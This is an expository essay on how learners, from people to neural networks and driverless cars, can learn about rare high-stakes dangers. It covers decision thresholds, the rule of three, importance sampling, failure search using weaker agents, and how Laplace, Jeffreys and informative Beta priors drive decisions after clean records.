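# Inductive biases and built-in priors for learning rare, high-stakes regularities

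## The problem of learning rare dangers, and the terms it needs

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. Animals, people and computer programs all need such biases because their conclusions go beyond their observations, and any set of observations is consistent with many conclusions. The need is greatest with rare dangers, because a learner may never observe one, so its protection has to come from something other than its own experience. Psychologists, biologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem.

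Suppose an action always brings a benefit of 1, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it also causes a harm of 100,000. A learner has 3,000 occasions in its life to take the action. The harm averages 10 per occasion (100,000 divided by 10,000), so the action loses 9 each time on average, or 27,000 over a life. About three lives in four contain no instance of the harm, so a learner that only counts its own outcomes will usually see an average of exactly 1 and judge the action good. A learner that meets the harm once errs in the other direction. Its average is about −32, more than three times worse than the correct figure of −9, which no single life of that length can produce.

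Car travel poses much the same problem. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, a paper from the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about 1 in every 100,000 person trips in the United States ended in a disabling injury. At 800 trips a year, a person who drives for fifty years makes 40,000 trips and has about a one in three chance of at least one such injury, if trips are independent and equally risky. The other two thirds of drivers never learn from such an injury. Meanwhile, wearing a belt takes a little effort and brings no noticeable benefit on a safe trip, so each safe trip without one rewards the driver for not wearing it. Slovic and his co-authors thought it unreasonable, on ordinary principles of learning, to expect people to buckle up voluntarily.

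### Regularities, exposures, biases and priors

A rare high-stakes regularity is a dependable link between a situation and an outcome that seldom occurs but is very harmful or beneficial when it does. An exposure is one occasion on which the outcome could have occurred. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. For a neural network, an exposure is one appearance of an item in its training data.

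The definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the instances (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). He argued that consistency alone is never enough to choose between generalisations. In the running example, "this action is harmless" and "this action does harm once in 10,000 times" are both consistent with 3,000 safe outcomes, so a learner that settles on either must have used something besides its record. But *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalisations consistent with any data gets every new case wrong, and a learner biased towards that one would do better to make no predictions.

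A learner can have biases in several places. The most obvious is the set of hypotheses it can consider. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a model that can only draw straight lines, y = Ax + B, in a world where y = x². More data will not help the model, because the right answer is not among its options.

A bias can also be a preference among the hypotheses that remain. The program C4.5 learns decision trees, which sort cases by a branching series of tests, and it prunes branches that seem to add little. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observed that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. In the running case, such a tree would always answer "safe", so it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would never warn of the danger.

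A network's architecture, the way its parts are connected, is another source of bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect a shape in one corner after learning to detect it in another. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes this property as equivariance over space, meaning that when the input shifts, the response shifts with it. A network without this architecture would have to learn the shape separately at each position, which is hard if the shape is rare.

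The learning algorithm can also carry a bias. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which in this example means changing both by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), it arrives at (1, 1), and starting from (2, −2), it arrives at (3, −1). For a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the first trained model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3, even though both fit the same training data perfectly.

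According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network with more parameters than data has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly but disagree everywhere else. The architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights), the scale of the starting weights and the stopping rule select among these settings, and none of them comes from the data. Using a network therefore does not remove the need for priors. But a bias towards simple or smooth solutions is very general and holds no information about which mushroom is poisonous. Researchers also do not yet have a good theory of which bias suits which data. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that choosing a training method or architecture for a given data set still relies largely on trial and error.

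A bias can exclude a hypothesis or merely disfavour it, a distinction that *How to Shift Bias* traces to Rendell's 1986 work. A learner that cannot represent a danger will not learn about it even after being hurt. If the learner only leans towards "safe", enough evidence can change its mind, but it may not encounter enough evidence of a rare danger in its lifetime. For large neural networks, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), from a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that such soft preferences matter more than hard limits on what the network can represent.

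A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities that the learner holds before seeing a given set of data. Natural selection or a designer supplies a built-in prior before the learner has any experience. The learner acquires a learned prior from earlier data or tasks and applies it to new ones. A pretrained language model, for example, applies priors learned from a very large body of text to each new problem.

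Whether a bias counts as built-in or learned can depend on when one takes the learner's own experience to begin. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes prior-fitted networks, which are trained only on artificial examples drawn from a prior that a designer specifies. The network learns the designer's assumptions from these examples and can then make approximately Bayesian inferences about real data. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) likewise treats a model's starting parameters as a place to put bias, and reports training models on piano music, protein sequences and other symbolic material before they see any language.

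### The decision threshold

How probable must a harm be before it is worth avoiding? Write p for the probability of harm on one exposure, b for the benefit and C for the cost. Taking the action is worth b − pC on average, and avoiding it is worth 0. Avoidance is therefore better whenever pC exceeds b, that is, whenever

p > b / C.

This ratio is the decision threshold. In the running case it is 1 in 100,000, and the true probability of harm, 1 in 10,000, is ten times as high, so the action is not worth taking. If the harm were a loss of only 1,000, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the action would be worth taking at the same probability of harm.

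Medicine has had an equivalent rule since Pauker and Kassirer proposed their threshold model for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If avoidance replaces treatment, H is the benefit of 1 that the learner gives up when no harm was coming, and B is 99,999 (the loss of 100,000 avoided, minus the benefit of 1 given up), so the threshold is again 1 in 100,000. The threshold for treating malaria is low. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills and they must act quickly, whereas they want near certainty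 before starting chemotherapy.

The rule tells a decision-maker how to maximize average gain, but people often don't follow it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they actually apply. Standard classification programs don't follow the rule either. They aim for accuracy, which Elkan explains is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, and in the running example that is 50,000 times too high. He recommends having the program estimate probabilities from the data as they stand, then taking the losses from errors into account when making the decision.

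### Knowing of a danger, estimating it and acting on it

That advice separates two tasks that are easily confused, but knowing that the danger exists at all comes before both. Chemical regulators have had to keep all three apart. They call an agent a hazard if it can cause harm, and use "risk" for the probability of harm under given conditions. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* describes hazard identification as distinguishing zero risk from "non-zero risk", and estimating the size of the risk as separate work. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983) also separates assessing a risk from managing it, because management requires value judgments about what risk is acceptable and what control is worth. Psychologists draw a similar line within causal learning. In *Structure and strength in causal induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005)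 distinguish whether a causal relationship exists from how strong it is.

A learner that knows a danger exists still needs to estimate its probability before deciding what to do. At the stakes of the running case, it should avoid a harm with probability 1 in 10,000 and accept one with probability 1 in a million. In *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026) criticize parts of European law for skipping this estimate. Ethanol and iodine are safe and useful disinfectants, but if regulators classified them as, for example, carcinogenic or toxic to reproduction, the rules on biocides would ban them regardless of dose.

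Estimating a small probability is often the hardest of the three. Toxicologists usually give animals high doses and then extrapolate to the low doses that people encounter. When the National Academies' committee wrote, the largest such experiment had used 24,000 animals. Its designers had aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent, but regulators wanted to know about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Several curves fitted the animal data about equally well but diverged, sometimes enormously, at the doses of interest. The committee thought an experiment large enough to choose between them was probably impossible, and recommended weighing the biological plausibility of each curve, which is a well-justified inductive bias.

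Even a sound estimate may not lead to action. In a farm-management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could insure against five natural hazards, each with an expected loss of $495 and a premium of $500. Seventy-three per cent of players insured against the hazard with a probability of 0.25 and a loss of $1,980, but only 33 per cent insured against the one with a probability of 0.002 that would mean the loss of the farm.

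The same researchers then changed the time span over which people thought about car accidents. They gave 79 volunteers, mostly students, the odds of injury and death either for a single trip or for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Although the underlying risk was the same, about 10 per cent of the single-trip group thought the figures would change their use of seat belts, while 39 per cent of the lifetime group expected to use them more. The comparison is confounded because each group also read a short argument, against belts in the single-trip group and for them in the lifetime group. The study also recorded only intentions, not what people did when driving.

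### Four sources of information

A learner can get its knowledge of a rare danger from its own observations, other people's reports, selection over its ancestors, or a designer. People make many everyday choices from observation alone. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give the examples of crossing a busy street and deciding whether to back up a hard drive. People making these choices typically don't have the kind of summary of possible outcomes and their odds that a weather forecast or medicine leaflet gives.

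Reports give people a much larger record of rare dangers than their own experience does. The travel survey behind the seat-belt figures put American car and truck travel at some 163 billion person trips a year, which at 1 injury in 100,000 trips means about 1.6 million disabling injuries annually. Most drivers never experience such an injury, but a public safety official with the national figures knows that they happen every day. Reports also distort the record. Slovic and colleagues remark that people know nuclear power mainly through news media, which cover breakdowns far more than normal operation. Someone who hears of every accident and none of the uneventful days learns that a danger exists but has very little basis for estimating its probability.

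Through natural selection, descendants can inherit the avoidance of a danger, as with evolved fears, if ancestors who avoided it left more offspring. The descendants don't need to experience the harm or know its probability. A designer can likewise build in a response, or can supply knowledge and leave the response to the learner. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) lists four points at which engineers add what they know to a machine-learning system: the training data, the set of hypotheses, the learning algorithm and the final choice of hypothesis. The engineers got most of this knowledge from other people's records.

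A language model relies mainly on reports, more of them than any person could read, and on its designers' choices. Researchers disagree about whether such a learner needs built-in priors or whether enough pooled data can replace them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) offers evidence for both views. Language models need trillions of words, while people, who start life with strong biases, need far fewer. But pretraining can itself produce biases that researchers had assumed a designer must build in.

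## How many observations a rare event requires

An event with probability p per exposure fails to happen on any one exposure with probability 1 − p. If exposures are independent and equally risky, the chance that n of them all pass without the event is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the running case, the chance that a life of 3,000 exposures contains no instance of the harm is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or 74 per cent. About 22 per cent of lives contain exactly one instance, and about 4 per cent contain more. The chance of seeing none falls slowly as exposures increase. After 10,000 exposures, which contain one harm on average, it is still 37 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 exposures, or ten lives.

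### What a clean record rules out

A learner that has seen no harm in n exposures can still put an upper bound on p, the probability of harm per exposure. If exposures are independent, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were higher than this bound, more than 95 per cent of sets of n exposures would include at least one harmful event.

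After one lifetime without the event, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the true risk and a hundred times the decision threshold. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the action would lose 99 per exposure on average. If it were zero, the action would gain 1. A lifetime without the event is compatible with both, and how likely the learner should consider the risks in that range depends on its prior. To bring the bound down to the threshold of 1 in 100,000, the learner needs about 300,000 exposures without the event, or a hundred lifetimes.

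An action that is safe enough can still fail this test. If the true risk is 1 in a million, well below the threshold, about a quarter of records with 300,000 exposures will contain at least one harm. One harm raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the learner then needs about 470,000 exposures in total, with no second harm, to pass.

It takes much less evidence to show that an action is too dangerous. If the risk were exactly at the threshold, only about 3 per cent of lives would contain a harm, so one harm in a lifetime is fair evidence that the risk is higher. But three in four learners never get this evidence, and the rest get it only by suffering a loss of 100,000.

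Estimating the size of the risk takes more data again. In n exposures the expected number of events is np, and the actual number varies from one record to another with a standard deviation of about √(np). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the relative error of the estimated rate, which is about

1 / √(np).

The precision therefore depends on how many events the learner has seen, however many exposures that took. A hundred events give a relative error of about 10 per cent. In the running case, a hundred events take a million exposures, or more than 300 lives. Estimating a fair coin's chance of heads equally well takes only 100 tosses. A single life contains 0.3 events on average, which gives a relative error of about 180 per cent.

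### Kinds of event that have not yet appeared

So far the learner has known which event to count. Often it doesn't, because the danger could come from any of a great many kinds of event, most of which it has never met. The mathematician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, found a way to estimate the total probability of all the unseen kinds together, which statisticians now call the missing mass. The estimate is

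(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

It works because the observations whose kind appears exactly once in the record are the only ones that would have been new to a learner who had already seen all the rest. Their share of the record is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet of test cars logs 10,000 unusual situations, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind in the log. The chance that the next unusual situation is of a new kind is then about 3 per cent, and calculating this doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist. However, nobody can work out from this estimate what the new kinds are or how much harm they do, so the unseen kinds could include all the serious dangers or none of them. The estimate is also too coarse for very rare kinds. If no kind appears exactly once in the log, the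 estimate is zero, yet a kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 unusual situations has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 10,000 entries.

For example, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven tens of millions of miles in Phoenix alone when it paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to the news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

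### Driverless cars and the human death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a well-known application of the rule of three, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. At the time, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

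The human rate has hardly changed since. The newest full-year figure from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, is 1.10 for 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the agency's rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, but the rate tends to be lower early in the year (it was 1.05 in the first half of 2025). At 1.10, the required distance is 272 million miles.

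Driverless cars have now driven that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million, according to a short news item from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo's record does include two deaths, however. *Data* recounts from the federal crash reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. In January of that year, a person also died in a San Francisco crash in which another car struck an empty Waymo. Neither death seems to be the Waymo car's fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count both. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 570 million miles.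 Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the fleet has recently added 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach the required distance around the end of 2027 if nobody else dies. The comparison would still be rough, because the national rate covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although the company keeps changing its software.

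Less severe crashes provide more evidence because they happen more often. For crashes that cause a serious injury or death, Waymo calculates a human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles on comparable streets, against 0.01 for its own cars. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that is about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. The analysis is the company's own, but Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, found a similar pattern in an earlier 50 million miles, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. At the national rate, only about 3 deaths would be expected over the 271 million miles, too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths alone.

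### The curse of rarity

All these figures apply to a learner that only has to count. A neural network has to adjust its weights, and the large volume of ordinary data can outweigh the few examples that matter. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, proved a theorem about how severe this problem can be.

Gradient descent works out which way to change the weights by averaging a contribution from each training example. Call one example's contribution X, and let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that the whole signal comes from the critical ones. They then compare the plain average of X over all n examples with a filtered average, in which every ordinary example counts as 0. Both are correct on average, but the plain average also contains the noise from ordinary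 examples. If X² is typically as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones, then

variance of the filtered average ≤ ρ × variance of the plain average.

To prove this, let μ be the true signal and E[X²] the average of X². For a single example, the plain variance is E[X²] − μ² and the filtered variance is ρE[X²] − μ². Because ρ is at most 1, the filtered variance is no larger than ρ times the plain variance, which is ρE[X²] − ρμ². Liu and Feng suggest that ρ could be around 1 in a million for driving. The plain average would then need at least a million times as many examples as the filtered one to reach the same precision.

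In a toy version of the running case, each ordinary exposure contributes +1 or −1 at random, each critical exposure contributes +1, and 1 exposure in 10,000 is critical. The filtered average is the number of critical exposures divided by n, so its relative error is 1/√(nρ), and reducing that error to 10 per cent takes a million exposures. The plain average has a relative error of 1/(ρ√n) and takes 10 billion exposures to reach the same accuracy. Filtering removes the noise but doesn't make critical exposures more frequent, so the learner still needs a million exposures.

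How well this analysis applies to real training depends on its assumptions. Liu and Feng think ordinary and critical examples are most likely to contribute similar amounts early in training, when the weights are still random. Once a network handles ordinary traffic well, its errors there are small, so there is less noise to remove. The assumption that ordinary driving holds no signal about danger is harder to accept. Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and they propose that future systems should likewise reason from normal events to rare ones, which depends on having an inductive bias.

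The same difficulty arises in health research. In *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) try to determine which families in Indonesia should get subsidised health insurance to reduce infant deaths. Most births provide little information about what prevents a death, so estimates of how the benefit differs between families have high variance. An earlier analysis of the same question did not attempt these estimates.

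### Learning from near misses

Widening the definition of "critical" is one way to get more critical examples. Liu and Feng argue against training on crashes alone, because a system also needs examples of crashes it avoided to learn which manoeuvres work. They add that much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving, which should not count as critical.

Near misses also help with measurement. If they happen 100 times as often as crashes, the same mileage lets us estimate their rate ten times as precisely. But the crash rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a crash. Using near misses as a stand-in for crashes therefore requires assuming that this chance is known, or at least that it is the same for the two drivers being compared. If one driver has half the near-miss rate of another but each near miss is twice as likely to become a crash,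 their crash rates are the same.

Serious injuries can stand in for deaths, much as near misses do for crashes, only if driverless crashes are about as likely to kill as human ones of the same recorded severity. Waymo's figures give reason for caution because its mix of crashes is different. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. The fall in deaths will be larger than the fall in injuries if these crashes kill less often than crashes at intersections, and smaller if they kill more often.

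### Sampling the dangerous situations on purpose

In importance sampling, the tester draws situations from a distribution in which danger is common, instead of waiting for danger to occur, and then weights each result to correct for drawing dangerous situations too often. A situation x with probability density p(x) in the real world and q(x) in the test gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated risk is the average of weight times outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

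Suppose the harm in the running case happens only on wet ground, 1 exposure in 1,000 is on wet ground, and 1 in 10 of those leads to harm. A tester who tries the action 1,000 times on wet ground will see about 100 harms. Weighting each harm by 1/1,000, the share of exposures on wet ground, gives an estimated overall rate of about 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 10 per cent. Random sampling would need a million exposures to get an error that small.

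To save those 999,000 exposures, the tester had to know how often the ground is wet and that the harm never happens when it is dry. If some harms do happen on dry ground, the test will miss them all, and its small error bars will be misleading. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states that, in general, the estimate is correct on average for any choice of q, as long as q is above zero for every situation that can both arise and lead to failure.

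The weights cause another problem when a situation has many parts, such as the position and speed of every nearby vehicle. If the parts are independent, the overall weight is the product of one factor for each part. Suppose each factor has an average of 1 but an average square of 1.1. With 100 parts, the average square of the product is 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000, so a few huge weights dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that this is why most tests of this type had covered only short scenes with few moving objects. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and colleagues used only safety-critical moments to train simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters, and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones.

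### Learning where a system fails from weaker versions of it

Importance sampling works best when the tester already knows roughly where the failures are. Uesato and his colleagues at DeepMind tried to learn this from a system's earlier failures. One of their systems controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as its training would have produced only two or three falls. It had fallen often earlier in training, and the researchers used those falls to train a second network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting posture. They then drew many postures, ran the finished system only from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until it fell.

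| Way of choosing the starting posture | Episodes needed to find one fall (median of five systems) |
|---|---|
| At random | 110,000 |
| Replaying postures that led to falls in training | 10,000 |
| Using the trained predictor | 33 |

Replaying old failures was much better than chance, and generalising from them was about 300 times better than replaying them. In a simulated driving task, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the predictor cut the median number of episodes from 1,000 to 5.

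Uesato and colleagues explicitly assume that the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the finished one fails. In their example, the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends on the situation and h on the version of the system. Weaker versions then fail more often, but the relative risk of different situations stays the same, so g can be learned from their failures, and g is enough to direct the search. The method would not work on a system whose training had removed every old type of failure and introduced a new one. Finding a failure also does not give its rate. To estimate the rate, they used the predictor to choose q in importance sampling. A poor predictor makes this estimate less efficient but does not bias it, as long as it gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

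### Simulators that learn from recordings

Both methods need a cheap way to stage dangerous situations, usually a simulator. Some developers now build simulators on generative world models, which are networks trained on recordings to generate plausible continuations of video and other sensor data. An engineer can use such a model to simulate a child running out from behind a van as many times as necessary.

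A simulated event is evidence about a real one only if the simulator correctly represents both how often the situation arises and what happens once it does. Physics can help predict what happens, since a simulator with the right equations for braking will give the right stopping distance without any recorded crashes. But a model that learned only from Waymo's driverless miles would have had about three serious-injury crashes to learn from, so nearly everything it generated about such crashes would come from its inductive biases.

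Frequencies are harder still, because they depend on what other people do. Liu and Feng warn that for behaviour with a probability of about 1 in a million, even a small absolute error can be fatal. If real drivers swerve into the next lane once in a million times and a model's drivers do so twice, the model is off by only 1 in a million, but its estimate of the resulting crashes is twice what it should be. A tester can check the frequencies of common behaviour against recordings, but checking those of rare behaviour takes the mileage that the simulator was supposed to save.

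### Whether a system has to see disasters to be safe from them

Some writers take numbers like these as a limit on what machines can learn. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that training a system to be safe against a disaster with probability p takes more than 1/p independent real-world samples, since a smaller set would probably contain no disasters. Here 1/p is the total number of samples, but Yao also describes the required data as "abundant examples of rare disasters", which readers could mistake for a requirement of about 1/p disasters. That would take far more data. In the running case, 1/p samples are 10,000 exposures and contain one harm on average, while 10,000 harms would take 100 million exposures.

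The larger demand is correct for a learner that cannot tell which of its exposures matter. In the toy version of the running case, the plain average needs 1/ρ² exposures, including 1/ρ critical events, before the signal is as large as the noise. A learner that can pick out the critical exposures needs only a handful of them. Driving also counts against the larger demand as a general rule. The human benchmark for serious crashes is about one in every 4.8 million miles, so 1/p crashes would be 4.8 million. Waymo's cars reached a rate 95 per cent lower with about three serious crashes in driverless service. The required number is not well defined either, because it depends on the unit of exposure. If the unit is a ten-mile trip instead of a mile, the number falls to 480,000 crashes, although the roads are just as dangerous.

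Yao's actual requirement of 1/p samples is consistent with Waymo's record, because Waymo has driven far more than 4.8 million miles. If anything, the requirement is too lenient for seeing an event, since 1/p samples give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But Yao assumes that a system can learn about a disaster only by observing a real one. The proof sketch derives the data needed for learning directly from the chance of observing the event, without justifying that step. The simulated body's falls are a counterexample, because the predictor located them from the falls of other versions. Similarly, drivers who have never crashed know about fatal crashes because other people have told them.

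Yao replies that real-world safety involves more rules than anyone could list, so no designer or report could supply them all. This has some force against a promise of perfect safety, and the missing mass is one measure of what any list leaves out. But the argument concerns unknown dangers, and many rare dangers are well known. The need for many observations is much stronger when the goal is to prove safety. A car could be safe from its first mile, but a regulator who accepts only randomly sampled real miles as evidence would still need about 3/p of them, without a single event, to conclude that the risk per mile is below p.

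## Why the prior decides when the event has not been seen

A learner that has taken an action 3,000 times without harm still has to decide whether to take it again. Its record is consistent with probabilities of harm both above and below the threshold at which the action stops being worth the risk, so the decision depends on the learner's prior.

Statisticians often write such assumptions as a Beta distribution, which gives each possible probability of harm p a weight proportional to

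p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The two positive numbers a and b work like an imaginary record of a harms in a + b exposures, so the estimate before any data is a/(a + b). The learner then adds its real exposures to the imaginary ones. After n exposures without harm, the estimate is

a / (a + b + n).

This is the average of the values of p that the learner still considers possible, each weighted by the probability the learner gives it. The learner needs only this average to decide, because the average value of the action, 1 − 100,000p, is linear in p.

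In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He treated all values of the unknown probability as equally likely, which means a = b = 1. His rule of succession gives a risk of 1/(n + 2) for a harm that has not yet happened. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts that Harold Jeffreys recommended a = b = ½ in 1946. Jeffreys's prior gives a risk of 1/(2n + 2).

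Two more learners start with informative priors. The fearful learner's prior puts the chance that such an action does harm at one in 10,000, with the weight of 10,000 exposures (a = 1, b = 9,999). The confident learner's prior has the same weight but puts the chance at one in a million (a = 0.01, b = 9,999.99).

| Prior | Estimated risk at the start | After 3,000 safe exposures | Average value of the next exposure |
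|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,002 | −32 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6,002 | −16 |
| Fearful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,000 | −7 |
| Confident | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,300,000 | +0.9 |

All four have the same data, but only the confident learner carries on. That is a mistake in the running example, because the true probability is 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in a million, the other three would be mistaken. Another 3,000 safe exposures would not change any of their decisions.

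The sum a + b controls how fast evidence moves the estimate. One harm in 3,000 exposures would raise the confident learner's estimate to about 1 in 13,000, and it would stop. A more stubborn learner might start from the same estimate of 1 in a million but give it the weight of a million exposures. One harm would raise its estimate only to about 1 in 500,000, and it would continue. At the true rate, it would need about ten harms, spread over more than thirty lives, before it stopped.

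A decision-maker doesn't always have to specify a full prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking an expert only whether certain priors are plausible. In the running case, a learner whose prior has the weight of 10,000 exposures will be exactly undecided after 3,000 safe ones if its initial estimate of the risk was about 1 in 77,000. To decide, it only has to say whether its initial estimate was higher or lower than that.

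### Priors that are supposed to express ignorance

After a clean record, Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors have a large effect on the result, although statisticians call them "noninformative" because they are supposed to have little. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that another standard choice sets both a and b to zero. As a and b shrink towards zero, so does the estimated risk, however short the clean record. In the running case, Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors therefore imply avoiding the action and the third implies taking it, though all three are standard ways to represent ignorance.

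These priors also make strong assumptions, even though they are meant to express ignorance. Because they are symmetric, they put half their weight on probabilities of harm above 0.5, which few people would believe of a new medicine or an unfamiliar road. Under Laplace's prior, the chance that the risk is below the threshold of the running case is 1 in 100,000, so a learner that uses it is almost certain, before it has any data, that the action is too dangerous.

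The choice of prior can change a hospital's decision. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. Laplace's rule gives the new agent a risk of 59 in 10,000, about four times that of the old one, so a hospital that followed the rule would not switch. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's risk, assume a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's is less than five times as high, and estimate a risk of about 2 in 10,000.

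Their figure seems low for so little evidence, since 167 patients given the old agent would all avoid a reaction 78 per cent of the time. The Beta distribution that fits their two judgements puts more than half its weight on risks below 1 in 100 million, but it also puts some weight on risks far above the old agent's. The absence of reactions so far mostly rules out those high risks. Someone who agreed with both judgements might still reject that prior after seeing its shape, so an informed prior needs checking too.

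Using a cautious upper bound instead of an estimate can also go wrong, because overestimating one risk can mean underestimating another. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended heavily on how often the test gives false positives. Taking the rule of three's upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a chance of about 2 per cent. An informed estimate of 1 in 14,000, based partly on medical experts' advice, gives about 5 per cent. The observed rate of zero would make it certain that she had the disorder.

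### Why a learner with a uniform prior never starts

Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk falls below the threshold only after about 100,000 safe exposures, or 33 lifetimes. Jeffreys' prior halves this number. But a learner using either prior would not try the action even once, because it would initially put the risk at 1 in 2, for an average loss of about 50,000. Trying the action to gain information would not be worth it either, because even a perfectly safe action brings only 3,000 over a lifetime.

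The same calculation applies to every new action with these stakes, including the harmless ones. Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible actions, of which ten are dangerous at the rate of the running case and the rest are harmless. Avoiding them all earns nothing, while taking them all earns 2,970,000 from the harmless ones and loses 270,000, on average, from the dangerous ones. If losses simply add up, avoiding every action is better than taking every action only when more than one in ten is dangerous.

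Uniform ignorance is also hard to define when harm can take several forms. With k possible outcomes, Laplace's rule gives each outcome not seen in n observations a probability of 1/(n + k). A learner that distinguishes only harm from no harm puts the risk after 3,000 safe exposures at 1 in 3,002. After the same 3,000 exposures, a learner that distinguishes fifty kinds of harm puts their combined risk at 1 in 61. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that critics have attacked the rule for giving novel events both too much and too little probability.

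One remedy is to give some prior weight to the possibility that the action never does harm. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes Jeffreys's 1933 proposal to give a third of the prior weight to "never", a third to "always" and a third to a uniform spread between them. A single safe exposure eliminates "always", and after n of them the estimated risk is 1/(n + 2)². If such a learner has somehow begun, it will conclude after only 315 safe exposures that the action is worth taking. But in the running case, 97 per cent of learners would get through 315 exposures safely and then wrongly carry on.

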